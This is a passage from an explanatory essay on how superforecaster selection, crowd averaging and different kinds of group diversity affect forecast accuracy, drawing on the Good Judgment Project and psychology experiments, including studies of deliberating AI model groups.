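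The organisers describe their methods in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of outcomes for more than 500 events, such as Russia's 2012 presidential election, and could update their estimates as news came in. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The training took about an hour and taught people to start with how often similar things had happened before, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence.

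At the end of each season, the project took the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. A season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, so a few lucky guesses were not enough to qualify. There were 60 superforecasters in the second year and about 180 by the fourth.

Even the volunteers who did not qualify were far from a random sample of the public. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, written by two of the project's researchers, reports that they had at least a bachelor's degree and were well above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) reports that about 83% were men and 74% were US citizens. The tournament therefore compared superforecasters with other educated people who liked forecasting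 enough to do it unpaid, and provides little evidence about how a random crowd of adults would have done.

### Superforecasters against other volunteers

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues give accuracy scores for each group. They measured how many standard deviations each person's accuracy was above or below the average on each question, then averaged over questions, so higher scores are better. The scores cover people who made at least ten predictions in a year and explained them in writing.

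| Year | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained | Trained teams | Superforecaster teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.02 | 0.24 | none yet |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.17 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Superforecasters kept a large lead over trained teams in all three years. If their first success had been pure luck, only about 2% of them would have reached the top 2% again. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% did. The rest slipped back, so luck had played a part, but most of the superforecasters' advantage was real.

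It is harder to tell how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from their individual ability and how much from working together. They worked in teams of about 12 and were more likely than other volunteers to share news and question their teammates. Karvetski and colleagues think that selection and team dynamics both contributed. To separate the two effects, the organisers could have assigned a random half of each year's top performers to ordinary teams. This would also have tested the fourth step of the argument by showing whether superforecasters do better or worse with less accurate teammates. The published comparisons include no mixed teams of this kind.

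### Crowds and prediction markets

Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's summary of the results. Ordinary teams beat the average of a crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The percentages appear to be reductions in Brier score. If the crowd scored 0.40, ordinary teams would score 0.36, markets 0.29 and superforecaster teams between 0.20 and 0.24. These scores are only rough, since the percentages may come from different sets of questions.

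These markets were much weaker than a stock exchange. Tetlock says in Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020) that traders competed mostly for reputation, with small prizes or none, and that most economists would not regard this as a robust test of markets. The selected groups' lead over ordinary teams and crowds is better evidence than the market comparison against the idea that selection harms a group.

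### Combining the forecasts

The project's official forecasts drew on other forecasters as well as superforecasters. Its most successful formula combined many people's probabilities, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. It then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1, a method called extremising.

The formula works with odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. Suppose two people each give an event a 70% chance. Their odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and so is the geometric mean of their odds. The formula raises this mean to a power a:

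combined odds = (geometric mean of the odds)ᵃ

The right value of a depends on what the two people know. If both have read the same newspaper article, the second forecast adds nothing, so a should be 1 and the answer should stay at 70%. If both would have said 50% beforehand and each then found separate evidence, both pieces of evidence should count. The combined odds are then 2.33², or 5.44, a probability of about 84%, so a should be 2. The project estimated a from past results instead of working out what each person knew.

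Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who think differently, a benefit of cognitive diversity that the mathematics of simple averages leaves out. Tetlock told Conversations with Tyler that cognitive diversity had helped in this way, because when people who usually disagree reach the same view, their average is probably too cautious. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project based how much it extremised on the diversity and sophistication of the pool. A team of similar people can treat its own agreement as weak evidence, so if all ten members give 70% for the same reason, the team should stay near 70%.

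Combining forecasts well made a large difference. The project made almost a million combined forecasts, and 86% of them were on the right side of 50%. Tetlock entered the tournament himself in the second year, when the combined forecast was more accurate than 99.8% of the people whose forecasts went into it. He could have matched it by copying it, but he changed it on some questions where he thought it was too bold. By his own account, he finished around the middle of the superforecasters.

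The members' accuracy may have mattered more than the formula used to combine their forecasts. AI Impacts notes that individual superforecasters did almost as well as the combined forecast, which suggests that much of the combined forecast's success came from favouring better forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, cite later research that also found that a crowd's skill may matter more than how its forecasts are collected or combined.

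### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

No published study supports the widely repeated claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced the claim to a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which had made a different comparison.

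Goldstein and colleagues compared the project's best formula with a prediction market in which analysts traded, on 139 questions. The formula used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Some of the confusion about this came from the organisers, since Mellers, Tetlock and others described the result as a victory for superforecasters in a 2017 article.

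The gap of about 30% also reflects how each side combined its forecasts. When the volunteers traded in their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts in theirs. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. This suggests that amateurs without secret information roughly matched the analysts when both used the same method, and did much better when their forecasts were combined with a better one.

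Even this does not show how amateurs compare with specialists because, as a commenter on the article points out, an analyst in the market could have been an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the rouble. The only study technicalities and colleagues found that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage in it was about 3%.

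### How alike are superforecasters?

Superforecasters have varied jobs. According to Luckbox, one was a plumber and another a mathematics professor. They seem more alike in other ways, and Tetlock noticed "marked similarities" among them at their conferences. Mellers and colleagues report that the project's better forecasters scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, abstract puzzles and numeracy tests. They were also more open-minded and enjoyed mental challenges more. Superforecasters had many of these traits even more strongly.

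Superforecasters were also more inclined to be secular, agnostic or atheist. According to Tetlock, they tended to dislike the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's argument that courts should not openly trade false convictions against false acquittals. Many law professors accept that argument because they think such openness would damage public trust in verdicts. Differences like these could matter when a forecast depends on what people hold sacred. But most published comparisons concern averages, and a group that is unusual on average can still hold a wide range of views. The covariance of superforecasters' errors on questions about the public would be better evidence of whether they share a blind spot than their IQ or religion is.

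Karvetski and colleagues looked for variety within individual forecasters' reasoning. They used software to score written explanations from 1 to 7 on dialectical complexity, which is how much a writer considers competing views and the tension between them. Across the project's forecasters, these scores correlated with accuracy at 0.28. After the researchers adjusted for length, training and teamwork, superforecasters' explanations scored only 0.09 points higher than other people's. Working in a team had almost as large an effect, at 0.08.

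Superforecaster teams' explanations were not very distinctive overall. Given one of their explanations and one from an ordinary trained team, a statistical model could tell which was which about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A high complexity score also doesn't show which views a forecaster considered. Someone who weighs a general's opinion against an economist's gets credit for complexity even if they never thought about voters.

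The same study found that accurate forecasters more often used comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past cases. In the Good Judgment Project, use of comparison classes had a correlation of 0.32 with accuracy. In a later IARPA tournament, forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile during the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch had been in 2017. The correlation suggests that one way a group can predict people whose thinking it does not share is to look at what happened in similar cases. For example, a forecaster who knows how many passengers complied with the last five transport rules may not need to imagine their reasons for complying.

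### Borrowing ideas from single-theory thinkers

Tetlock divides political thinkers into foxes, who combine many small ideas, and hedgehogs, who explain nearly everything with one big idea. Superforecasters mostly resemble foxes. At Tetlock's 2015 seminar, the political scientist Margaret Levi asked whether superforecasters would be as good without hedgehogs' ideas to draw on. He answered that they probably would not.

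Tetlock said foxes had a somewhat parasitic approach, because they take the best parts of other people's theories. They might take one idea from a liberal and another from a conservative without feeling loyal to either. Hedgehogs can also think of good questions. Tetlock's example was the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, who championed the idea that globalisation had made the world flat. Tetlock called him an extraordinarily insightful question generator but said there was no evidence that he was a good forecaster.

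If Tetlock is right, a team of similar thinkers can rely on cognitive diversity that exists mostly outside the team. Its members can read the hedgehogs' books but leave the hedgehogs off the team, so that their overconfident probabilities don't enter the average. This works less well when people with a different view do not publish it. A forecaster can easily find Friedman's opinion of free trade, but a passenger who will refuse a mask because nobody at work wears one has probably not published that reason. Tetlock's answer was also a judgment about what would happen if there were no hedgehogs, which no experiment had tested.

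### Small crowds chosen for past accuracy

The Good Judgment Project had thousands of volunteers to choose from, but an employer may have only a few dozen. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested whether it is better to average everyone's estimates, follow the person with the best record, or average the estimates of a few people with good records. They used about 31,700 laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and about 28,000 professional forecasts of the American economy from 1969 to 2009.

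The table shows how much smaller each method's average error was than a typical individual's. The small crowds had two to ten members, and the figures are averages over those sizes.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Best person in the last round | 12% | 15% |
| Best person on the longer record | 25% | 10% |
| Small crowd chosen on the last round | 34% | 26% |
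| Small crowd chosen on the longer record | 42% | 24% |

Relying on one top forecaster was a poor strategy. In the second half of 2005, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate economist in a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50. In the next half-year, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Small crowds were more reliable because one member's bad luck mattered less.

Small crowds chosen for skill at least roughly matched the whole crowd and sometimes beat it. In economic forecasting, a crowd of the three people who had done best in the last round beat the average of everyone. In the laboratory, crowds chosen on one round of results did not beat everyone's average, but a crowd of seven chosen on a longer record did. Selection therefore needs good evidence of skill, and the amount needed depends on the task.

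People do not always choose forecasters well, even when they can see past records. In another of the experiments, 80 students repeatedly chose whose forecasts to use from a panel of 11 economists. Only 16 did better than they would have by averaging all 11 forecasts every time. Students who could form small crowds most often chose two people, but a crowd of six would have had the smallest error.

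None of this evidence supports adding weak forecasters just to make a group more varied. But ranking people by their own accuracy ignores whether they repeat one another's mistakes. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe Budescu and Chen's alternative, the contribution score, which measures how much a person's forecasts improve or worsen the crowd's. If a crowd has an average Brier score of 0.20 with Maria and 0.22 without her, she improves it by 0.02, even if her own score is a poor 0.35. A manager could use these scores to find useful outsiders without guessing which kind of diversity matters. But Maria might improve the crowd's forecasts about oil prices and not its forecasts about masks.

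### Brexit and the 2016 American election

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, and in November Donald Trump won the American presidential election. Good Judgment's superforecasters had given each result less than a 50% chance. People criticize them most often for these two misses, and both events depended on how millions of people voted.

Most other methods leaned the same way. On the eve of the Brexit vote, the *Financial Times* average of polls had Remain ahead by only 48% to 46%. Betting markets gave Leave about one chance in four or less, though the polls were close enough to suggest more doubt. Before the American election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight used polls to give Trump about a 29% chance, the *New York Times* gave him 15%, and betting markets were at around 20%. The markets were open to people with any way of thinking, and they favored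 the losing side both times.

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave the underdog a 25% chance in each of ten separate votes, five or more underdogs would win about 8% of the time. Two surprises in one year are therefore weak evidence about calibration. Judging it requires many such forecasts. Out of 100 independent events with a 25% chance, between 16 and 34 would normally happen.

The forecasts could still have shared an error, because nearly everyone had read the same polls. A review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research found that many state polls in 2016 included too many graduates, who tended to favour Clinton, and were not adjusted to correct for this. The vaccine team makes the same mistake when it treats its own careful members as a random sample. Pollsters could have reduced the error by giving more weight to the voters without degrees whom they had already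 interviewed. A forecasting team with a few Trump supporters might have doubted the polls sooner, but those members would still have had to estimate how many other people would vote as they did.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence give a clearer example of different groups making the same mistake, because the evidence does not rest on the results of two votes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own March 2025 figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were also too cautious, although many readers had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

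Adding ordinary people to the superforecasters would not have corrected this, since both groups were wrong in the same direction. Adding AI experts would have helped somewhat. Company leaders were the only group whose forecasts tended to be too high, so including them could have improved the average more. But they profit from high expectations, so a sensible team in early 2025 had good reason to discount what they said.

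technicalities and colleagues had suggested in 2022, with 40% confidence, that knowledge of the subject might matter more in machine learning than in the usual forecasting questions. Todd's comparison fits that suggestion. It is weak evidence about calibration, because one surprise, such as an unexpectedly good training method, can make many forecasts too low at once. It also concerns technology more than public behaviour.

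### How many questions were about the public?

The Good Judgment Project's record would be stronger evidence of how well skilled forecasters predict the public's behavior if more of its questions had depended on ordinary people's decisions. Some did, including one Good Authority mentions about how many Syrian refugees the United Nations would have registered by April 2012, which depended partly on what many families decided. But Good Authority's other examples include a North Korean nuclear test, a United Nations vote on Palestine and the price of oil.

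No published count separates questions about mass behaviour from the rest. The closest is Karvetski and colleagues' breakdown by topic of the 399 questions in a later IARPA tournament, held in 2019. Of these, 279 (70%) were about politics and international relations, 55 about economics and finance, 31 about health and disease, 19 about natural science and climate, and 15 about technology. But a question's topic does not show whether it was about mass behaviour. One political question was whether the president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo would appoint a prime minister by the end of July, which was mostly up to one man. Another was whether Hong Kong's leader, Carrie Lam, would face a serious disruption to her leadership during a summer of mass protests.

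A blind spot could easily disappear in an average over such a mixture. Suppose that 20 of 400 questions depend on mass behaviour, and that a team has a Brier score of 0.20 on the other 380 but a terrible 0.60 on those 20. Its overall score is

(380 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.60) ÷ 400 = 0.22

A rival that scored 0.30 on every question would lose the tournament but be twice as good at predicting the public. Nothing in the project's results suggests that superforecasters were this bad at such questions, but their overall lead doesn't rule it out. The project's data are public, so researchers could rate how much each question depended on ordinary people's choices and check whether the superforecasters' lead was smaller on questions that depended on them more.

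In March 2020, on Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Tetlock who could best estimate how far people would cut back on risky behaviour because they feared the coronavirus. Cowen suggested epidemiologists, other social scientists, economists or superforecasters. Tetlock said he would want an interdisciplinary team, so he did not propose leaving such questions to superforecasters alone.

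## Which kinds of diversity have improved group judgments in tests?

Tetlock was relying on his own judgment when he said he would want an interdisciplinary team for the coronavirus question. Psychologists have tested whether diversity helps by varying who is in a group, or how its members think, and measuring the error of the group's answer. The tests closest to step 4 compare gut feeling with careful analysis, which is roughly the difference that the bat-and-ball problem measures.

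### Mixing intuition with analysis

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, asked 152 people for the dates of 40 historical events. They told one group to answer by intuition, with seven seconds per question. They told another to think carefully about their reasons and ignore first impressions, with no time limit. A third group got no instructions about how to think. They then drew thousands of random crowds by computer, averaged the estimates in each, and measured how far each average was from the true date. A mixed crowd took half its members from the intuitive group and half from the analytical one.

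They repeated this with two other tasks. In one, 98 people gave probabilities for the results of 48 matches at the 2018 football World Cup. In the other, 3,695 online workers each guessed one person's weight from a photograph. The table gives the average error of the largest crowds. For the football matches, the error is the distance between the crowd's probabilities and those implied by betting odds, because nobody knows the true probability of a result.

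| Task | Crowd size | Analysis only | Intuition only | No instructions | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical dates (years) | 48 | 87.7 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| Football results (percentage points) | 31 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| Body weight (pounds) | 30 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

Mixing analytical and intuitive people cut the error by 40% for the dates, 34% for the football and 27% for the weights compared with analysis alone, and by 36%, 27% and 41% compared with intuition alone. The gains were smaller in crowds of two, where one person of each kind had 6%, 25% and 16% less error than two analytical people. This fits Lamberson and Page's model, in which shared errors matter more as a group grows. People shared less of their error with the other kind of thinker than with their own. For the football matches, the correlation between errors was 0.79 for two analytical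 people, 0.83 for two intuitive people and 0.41 for one of each.

The weight task comes closest to testing what happens when less able people join a good team. Analytical guesses were off by 31.6 pounds on average and intuitive guesses by 39.5, yet replacing half of an analytical crowd with intuitive guessers still cut the crowd's error by more than a quarter.

This gain is surprisingly large. If the two kinds of crowd had always erred in the same direction, the mixed crowd's average error would have been about halfway between theirs, at 30.3 pounds. It was 19.8, so on many photographs one kind must have guessed too high and the other too low. When that happens, the mixed crowd's error is below the halfway figure by the smaller of the two errors. The average reduction across all 40 photographs was 10.5 pounds. If the crowds erred in opposite directions on half of them, then on those photographs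 the smaller error averaged 21 pounds and the two crowds' guesses were at least 42 pounds apart on average. That is a large difference for a time limit and a few sentences of instruction to produce, so the finding needs repeating before anyone designs a team around it. It is also odd that people without instructions, who presumably used some of each kind of thinking, did little or no better than the crowds that used only one.

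The football forecasts were poor even after mixing. The average Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for the three possible results, improved from 0.75 to 0.69. Someone who gave each result a one-in-three chance would have done better, scoring (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67 on every match. A team of skilled forecasters would probably have fewer large errors for intuition to offset.

Keck and Tang's instructions only changed how people thought for a few minutes. A careful reasoner who answers in seven seconds still has the same friends, knowledge and trust in the health ministry. A passenger who distrusts the ministry may differ from that reasoner in all of these, so adding such people to a group could increase its diversity more than the instructions did. They could also be much less accurate. For instance, Keck and Tang expect intuition to do harm in tasks that need formal logic.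 None of their tasks involved predicting what the public would do.

### Why background is a weak substitute

Organisations often recruit for demographic diversity in the hope that people from different backgrounds will make different mistakes. Stephanie de Oliveira and Richard Nisbett tested this idea in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (2018). According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), their participants made predictions, including the points in a football game, votes for presidential candidates and opinions on political statements. The researchers then averaged the answers of eight people at a time.

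Crowds with mixed backgrounds were sometimes more accurate than crowds with similar backgrounds, but usually only slightly. Votes and political opinions are much closer than weights in photographs to what a government wants to forecast, so this result deserves more attention than its size might suggest.

De Oliveira and Nisbett name three conditions that a small mixed crowd needs to beat a homogeneous one. Background must predict people's judgments, the difference between the groups must be at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates must lie on opposite sides of the true value. If 50% of the public supports a policy, and individual estimates within each of two social groups have a standard deviation of 20 points, this individual variation adds 20²/8 = 50 to the expected squared error of any crowd of eight. The rest of the expected squared error depends on how far the groups' averages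 are from the true 50%.

| Average estimates of the two groups | Squared error, all eight from one group | Squared error, four from each | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 and 52 | 54 | 50 | 7% |
| 45 and 55 | 75 | 50 | 33% |
| 60 and 64 | 198 | 194 | 2% |
| 60 and 70 | 300 | 275 | 8% |

Each figure for one group is the average of the two groups' figures. Mixing the groups always reduces this average squared error by the square of half the difference between the groups' averages, which is 2² = 4 for a difference of 4 points and 5² = 25 for a difference of 10. When both groups guess too high, this reduction is small compared with the error they share. In the last row, a crowd drawn only from the group that averages 60 would have a squared error of 150, so adding people from the other group would make its error much larger.

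De Oliveira and Nisbett found that real judgment tasks rarely meet all three conditions. As de Oliveira put it, "not all women think alike, not all liberals think alike". In the example with averages of 48 and 52, the difference between the groups accounts for only about 1% of the variation in a population made up equally of both, so eight people from one group would have nearly as much variety as a mixed eight. In a student thesis, Baars examined how the errors of 162 participants correlated. The correlations were not significantly lower in samples whose members differed in one demographic trait than in samples of similar people.

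Political identity can be an exception when people judge political material. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* describes work by Cameron Martel and colleagues on crowds that rate the reliability of news. Democrats and Republicans are each quicker to flag the other side's content as misleading, so their biases largely cancel in a balanced crowd. The ratings of such crowds closely resemble those of professional fact-checkers. Party strongly predicts judgment in this task, whereas a forecaster's party made little difference in the mask study by Dimant and colleagues.

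A manager could also measure differences in performance instead of guessing them from background. The same article describes experiments by Jennifer Corbett and Jaap Munneke in which 34 people searched for rare targets in mammograms or baggage scans. Averaging people's separate responses raised accuracy by 10% to 22%, and the gain was largest when the researchers paired people who had performed most differently on a basic visual task. A forecasting team would need an equivalent test for judgments about the public.

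### Group size in a forecasting experiment

In *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021) tested groups on real geopolitical questions. They surveyed 193 people on 29 traits, including age, education, politics, recent travel and performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test. They then randomly assigned the half of the sample closest to the average to work with either the most similar or the most dissimilar quarter, in groups of about five or about 25.

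Each person answered eight questions immediately and again after searching the web. The groups then discussed each question in an online chat, and members gave a final private forecast. For each arrangement, Pescetelli and colleagues took the median forecast of each group and, where there were several small groups, the median of those medians. The table shows the Brier scores their statistical model estimated for the final forecasts, on the doubled scale, where an answer of 50% scores 0.5.

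| Arrangement | Similar members | Dissimilar members |
|---|---|---|
| One group of about 25 | 0.160 | 0.091 |
| Several groups of about 5 | 0.070 | 0.101 |

Diversity cut the large groups' error by 43% but raised the small groups' error by about 45%. For an event that did not happen, the large groups' scores are equivalent to giving it a probability of about 28% when members were similar and 21% when they were dissimilar. Several small groups of similar people scored best, so dividing a crowd into independent groups helped more than making it diverse.

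These figures are uncertain. The 43% reduction compares just two groups, one large group of each kind, on eight questions. The effects of diversity were no longer statistically significant once Pescetelli and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run, and they had not predicted that diversity would help large groups more than small ones. One of their explanations is that a large diverse group is more likely to include someone who knows about an obscure subject, but, as they point out, this does not explain why diversity made small groups worse.

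Pescetelli and colleagues also found that similar people's forecasts were more alike than dissimilar people's, but only after the web search. The correlation between how different two people were and how closely their forecasts agreed was then −0.39. People's traits may have mattered because they led people to different information, but the researchers had not predicted this result either, and they advise caution.

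### Pushing people apart on purpose

In *Extremizing Judgements Produces More Inaccurate Individuals but Wiser Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas (2023) created disagreement within crowds without changing their members. They used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just considered. For example, half of a crowd could first say whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 10 metres, and the other half whether it is taller or shorter than 1,000 metres, before everyone estimates its height.

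In their simulated example, the true answer is 324 and a crowd without anchors averages 250, which is 74 too low. In their model of anchoring, the low anchor pulls half of the crowd down to an average of about 109, and the high anchor pulls the other half up to about 488. Each half is much further from the truth than the crowd without anchors, but together they average about 298, which is 26 too low.

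In three experiments, the anchors made individuals less accurate but the crowd's average more accurate. In the first, 120 Americans estimated 14 quantities, and in the second, 396 Argentinians estimated 30 percentages. In the third, during the summer of 2020, 620 Americans predicted the following week's Covid-19 cases and deaths. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds*, the later journal article, reports the same pattern in four experiments with 1,362 people.

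The published effect sizes do not show what share of the error disappeared. For the largest crowds, the improvement was between 1.04 and 1.84 standard deviations. These are standard deviations among crowds that the researchers drew repeatedly from the same answers. Crowds drawn this way vary less as they get bigger, so the same improvement equals more standard deviations in a larger crowd.

The result also depends on the anchors. In the Eiffel Tower example, the average rises because 1,000 is much further above the crowd's first estimate than 10 is below it. If the high anchor were 400, the same model would give an average of about 246, slightly worse than using no anchors. Whoever chooses the anchors therefore needs a rough idea of the plausible range. For Covid-19, the researchers set the anchors at a hundredth and a hundred times the recent figures.

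The anchoring experiments confirm that worse individual estimates can produce a better average, as the diversity prediction theorem allows. They do not show that knowing how other people think is useful, because an anchor of 10 metres gives no information about that. A team of very similar reasoners could use the method without recruiting anyone.

### What changes when the group talks

Most of these experiments averaged the answers of people who never spoke to one another, but members of a real team usually talk. Suppose eight members of the ministry's team predict 85% of passengers will wear masks, while two newcomers predict 45%. The average is 77%, which is 22 points above the true figure of 55%. If the newcomers defer to the majority, everyone says 85% and the error grows to 30 points. If the newcomers explain why passengers resent the ministry and the others believe them, the forecast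 could fall well below 77%.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Collective Intelligence* describes the danger of herding, in which people adjust their beliefs to one another's and their errors stop cancelling out. But Fleischfresser, in *Crowds within crowds are wiser still*, reports on Argentinian research in which small groups that deliberated were much more accurate than a large crowd of people guessing separately.

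Discussion works well when people can recognise a right answer once somebody explains it. Karadzhov and colleagues analysed 500 online conversations about a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Players had to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people choose the vowel and the even number. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel behind the odd number would break the rule, while nothing behind the even number could.

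After talking, 64% of the groups did better than their members had done alone. In 44% of the groups that ended with at least one correct answer, nobody had started with it. Groups that began with more different answers improved more, even when none of those answers was right. Once Karadzhov and colleagues accounted for the number of different starting answers, group size did not help predict improvement. This is good evidence that variety helps a group move away from a wrong answer its members share. But members could check their answers as they talked, like the solvers in Hong and Page's model.

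Reading diverse views may not be enough to improve a person's judgment. In *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), 518 laypeople forecast trends such as carbon dioxide levels and American poverty. Each then saw forecasts and reasons, either similar or diverse, that supposedly came from five teammates. The diverse views made no significant difference to individual accuracy. People who saw similar views changed their own forecasts more often, which suggests that agreement was more persuasive than variety. Chen did not test whether the diverse views improved the average of everyone's forecasts.

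### Knowledge that only one member has

A group can also fail to use what its members know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile experiments, in which they divide the facts among the members so that the best option looks worse to each of them than it is. Suppose the ministry is choosing between two mask campaigns, and campaign A has six advantages while campaign B has three. All three members of a committee know B's three advantages, but A's six are split among them, two each. Each member alone prefers B by three to two. If they shared everything, they would prefer A by six to three.

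In the classic experiment, published in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose between fictional candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, but only 18% did when the researchers gave each member only part of it. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information.

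Chance explains part of the failure. If each member of a team of ten has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all ten know has about a 97% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7¹⁰), while a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance. The newcomer to a rational team has this second kind of knowledge, because no other member knows how people in the newcomer's circle talk about the ministry. A chairperson can make such facts more likely to come up by collecting everyone's forecasts and reasons in writing before the discussion starts.

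Researchers can study groups whose members are identical by using copies of one AI model. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. Groups with one model from each company estimated the number of disks in a jar and discussed their answers until they agreed. The agreed answers had a squared error 16% lower than the average of the first answers, measured on a logarithmic scale. Discussion did not improve the results of three copies of one model, either on this task or when judging scientific papers. But the best single model, working alone, beat the mixed groups in three of the four tasks. The best model was Google's for the jars and football forecasts and Anthropic's for the papers, so a user could not have known in advance which one to rely on.

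Copies of one model can benefit from talking if they start with different information. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini questions from a prediction market, with some documents shared by all three and others given to only one. After the copies exchanged reasons, their combined forecasts had Brier scores (a measure of forecast error) 12% to 18% lower than those of the best competing methods. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all three read the same documents. This experiment varied only what the members knew, while experiments with people usually also vary who the members are.

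### Conflict and scrutiny in working teams

Diversity can also make it harder for people to work together. In a meta-analysis of 406 effects from 38,304 teams, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues found that demographic diversity was associated with more social categorisation, in which members sort one another into "us" and "them". They had expected diversity to help teams exchange and use information but to harm them through this sorting.

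The overall relationship between diversity and team performance is close to zero, so the two effects may roughly cancel. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. The average correlations with performance were positive but below 0.1 for demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity, and somewhat higher for complex or creative tasks. The review *Composition considerations for fluid teams* lists correlations of −0.06 to 0.04 from earlier meta-analyses that measured age and gender diversity separately.

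If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.1 means that the more diverse of two random teams performs better about 53% of the time. These are averages over very different kinds of work, and few of the teams made forecasts. But they give an employer little reason to expect diversity, even cognitive diversity, to improve performance in general.

The tension that diversity creates sometimes seems to be useful. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues, who had people in Southeast Asia and North America trade in an artificial property market. Although all traders had the information they needed to work out the correct prices, prices were more accurate and there were fewer bubbles in ethnically mixed markets than in markets where everyone had the same ethnicity. One proposed explanation is that people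 trust the judgment of others like themselves too readily, and so copy their mistakes. If that is right, a newcomer from a different background could improve a team's accuracy just by making the others check one another's claims, even without knowing anything they don't.

Research on Wikipedia has found similar results. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) estimated editors' politics from their past edits to political pages. Articles by teams that mixed liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than those by politically similar teams, on both scientific and political subjects. The mixed teams argued more, but their debates were longer and focused more on substance. The editors were not randomly assigned to teams, so those who chose to work with opponents may have been unusually patient. Wikipedia also requires editors to cite sources, which helps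 them settle disputes.

The table compares the main results. The percentages are changes in the group's error.

| Study | Kind of diversity | Task | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keck and Tang | Intuition and analysis, by instruction | Historical dates | 40% less error than analysis alone |
| Keck and Tang | Intuition and analysis, by instruction | Football results | 34% less than analysis alone, measured against betting odds |
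| Keck and Tang | Intuition and analysis, by instruction | Body weight | 27% less than analysis alone |
| de Oliveira and Nisbett | Social background | Votes, opinions, sports scores and others | Usually very small |
| Pescetelli and colleagues | 29 personal traits | Geopolitical forecasts | 43% less in a large group, about 45% more in small groups |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas | Opposite anchors | General knowledge and Covid-19 forecasts | Less error in all three experiments |
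| Karadzhov and colleagues | Different starting answers | Logic puzzle with discussion | More improvement with more starting answers |
| Chen | Other people's views | One-year forecasts | No significant change in individual accuracy |
| Wallrich and colleagues | Demographic, job-related and cognitive | Team performance | Average correlations below 0.1 |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues | Three different AI models | Disks in a jar, with discussion | 16% less than averaging; no gain for copies of one model |

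## Can a rational group learn how others think without changing its members?

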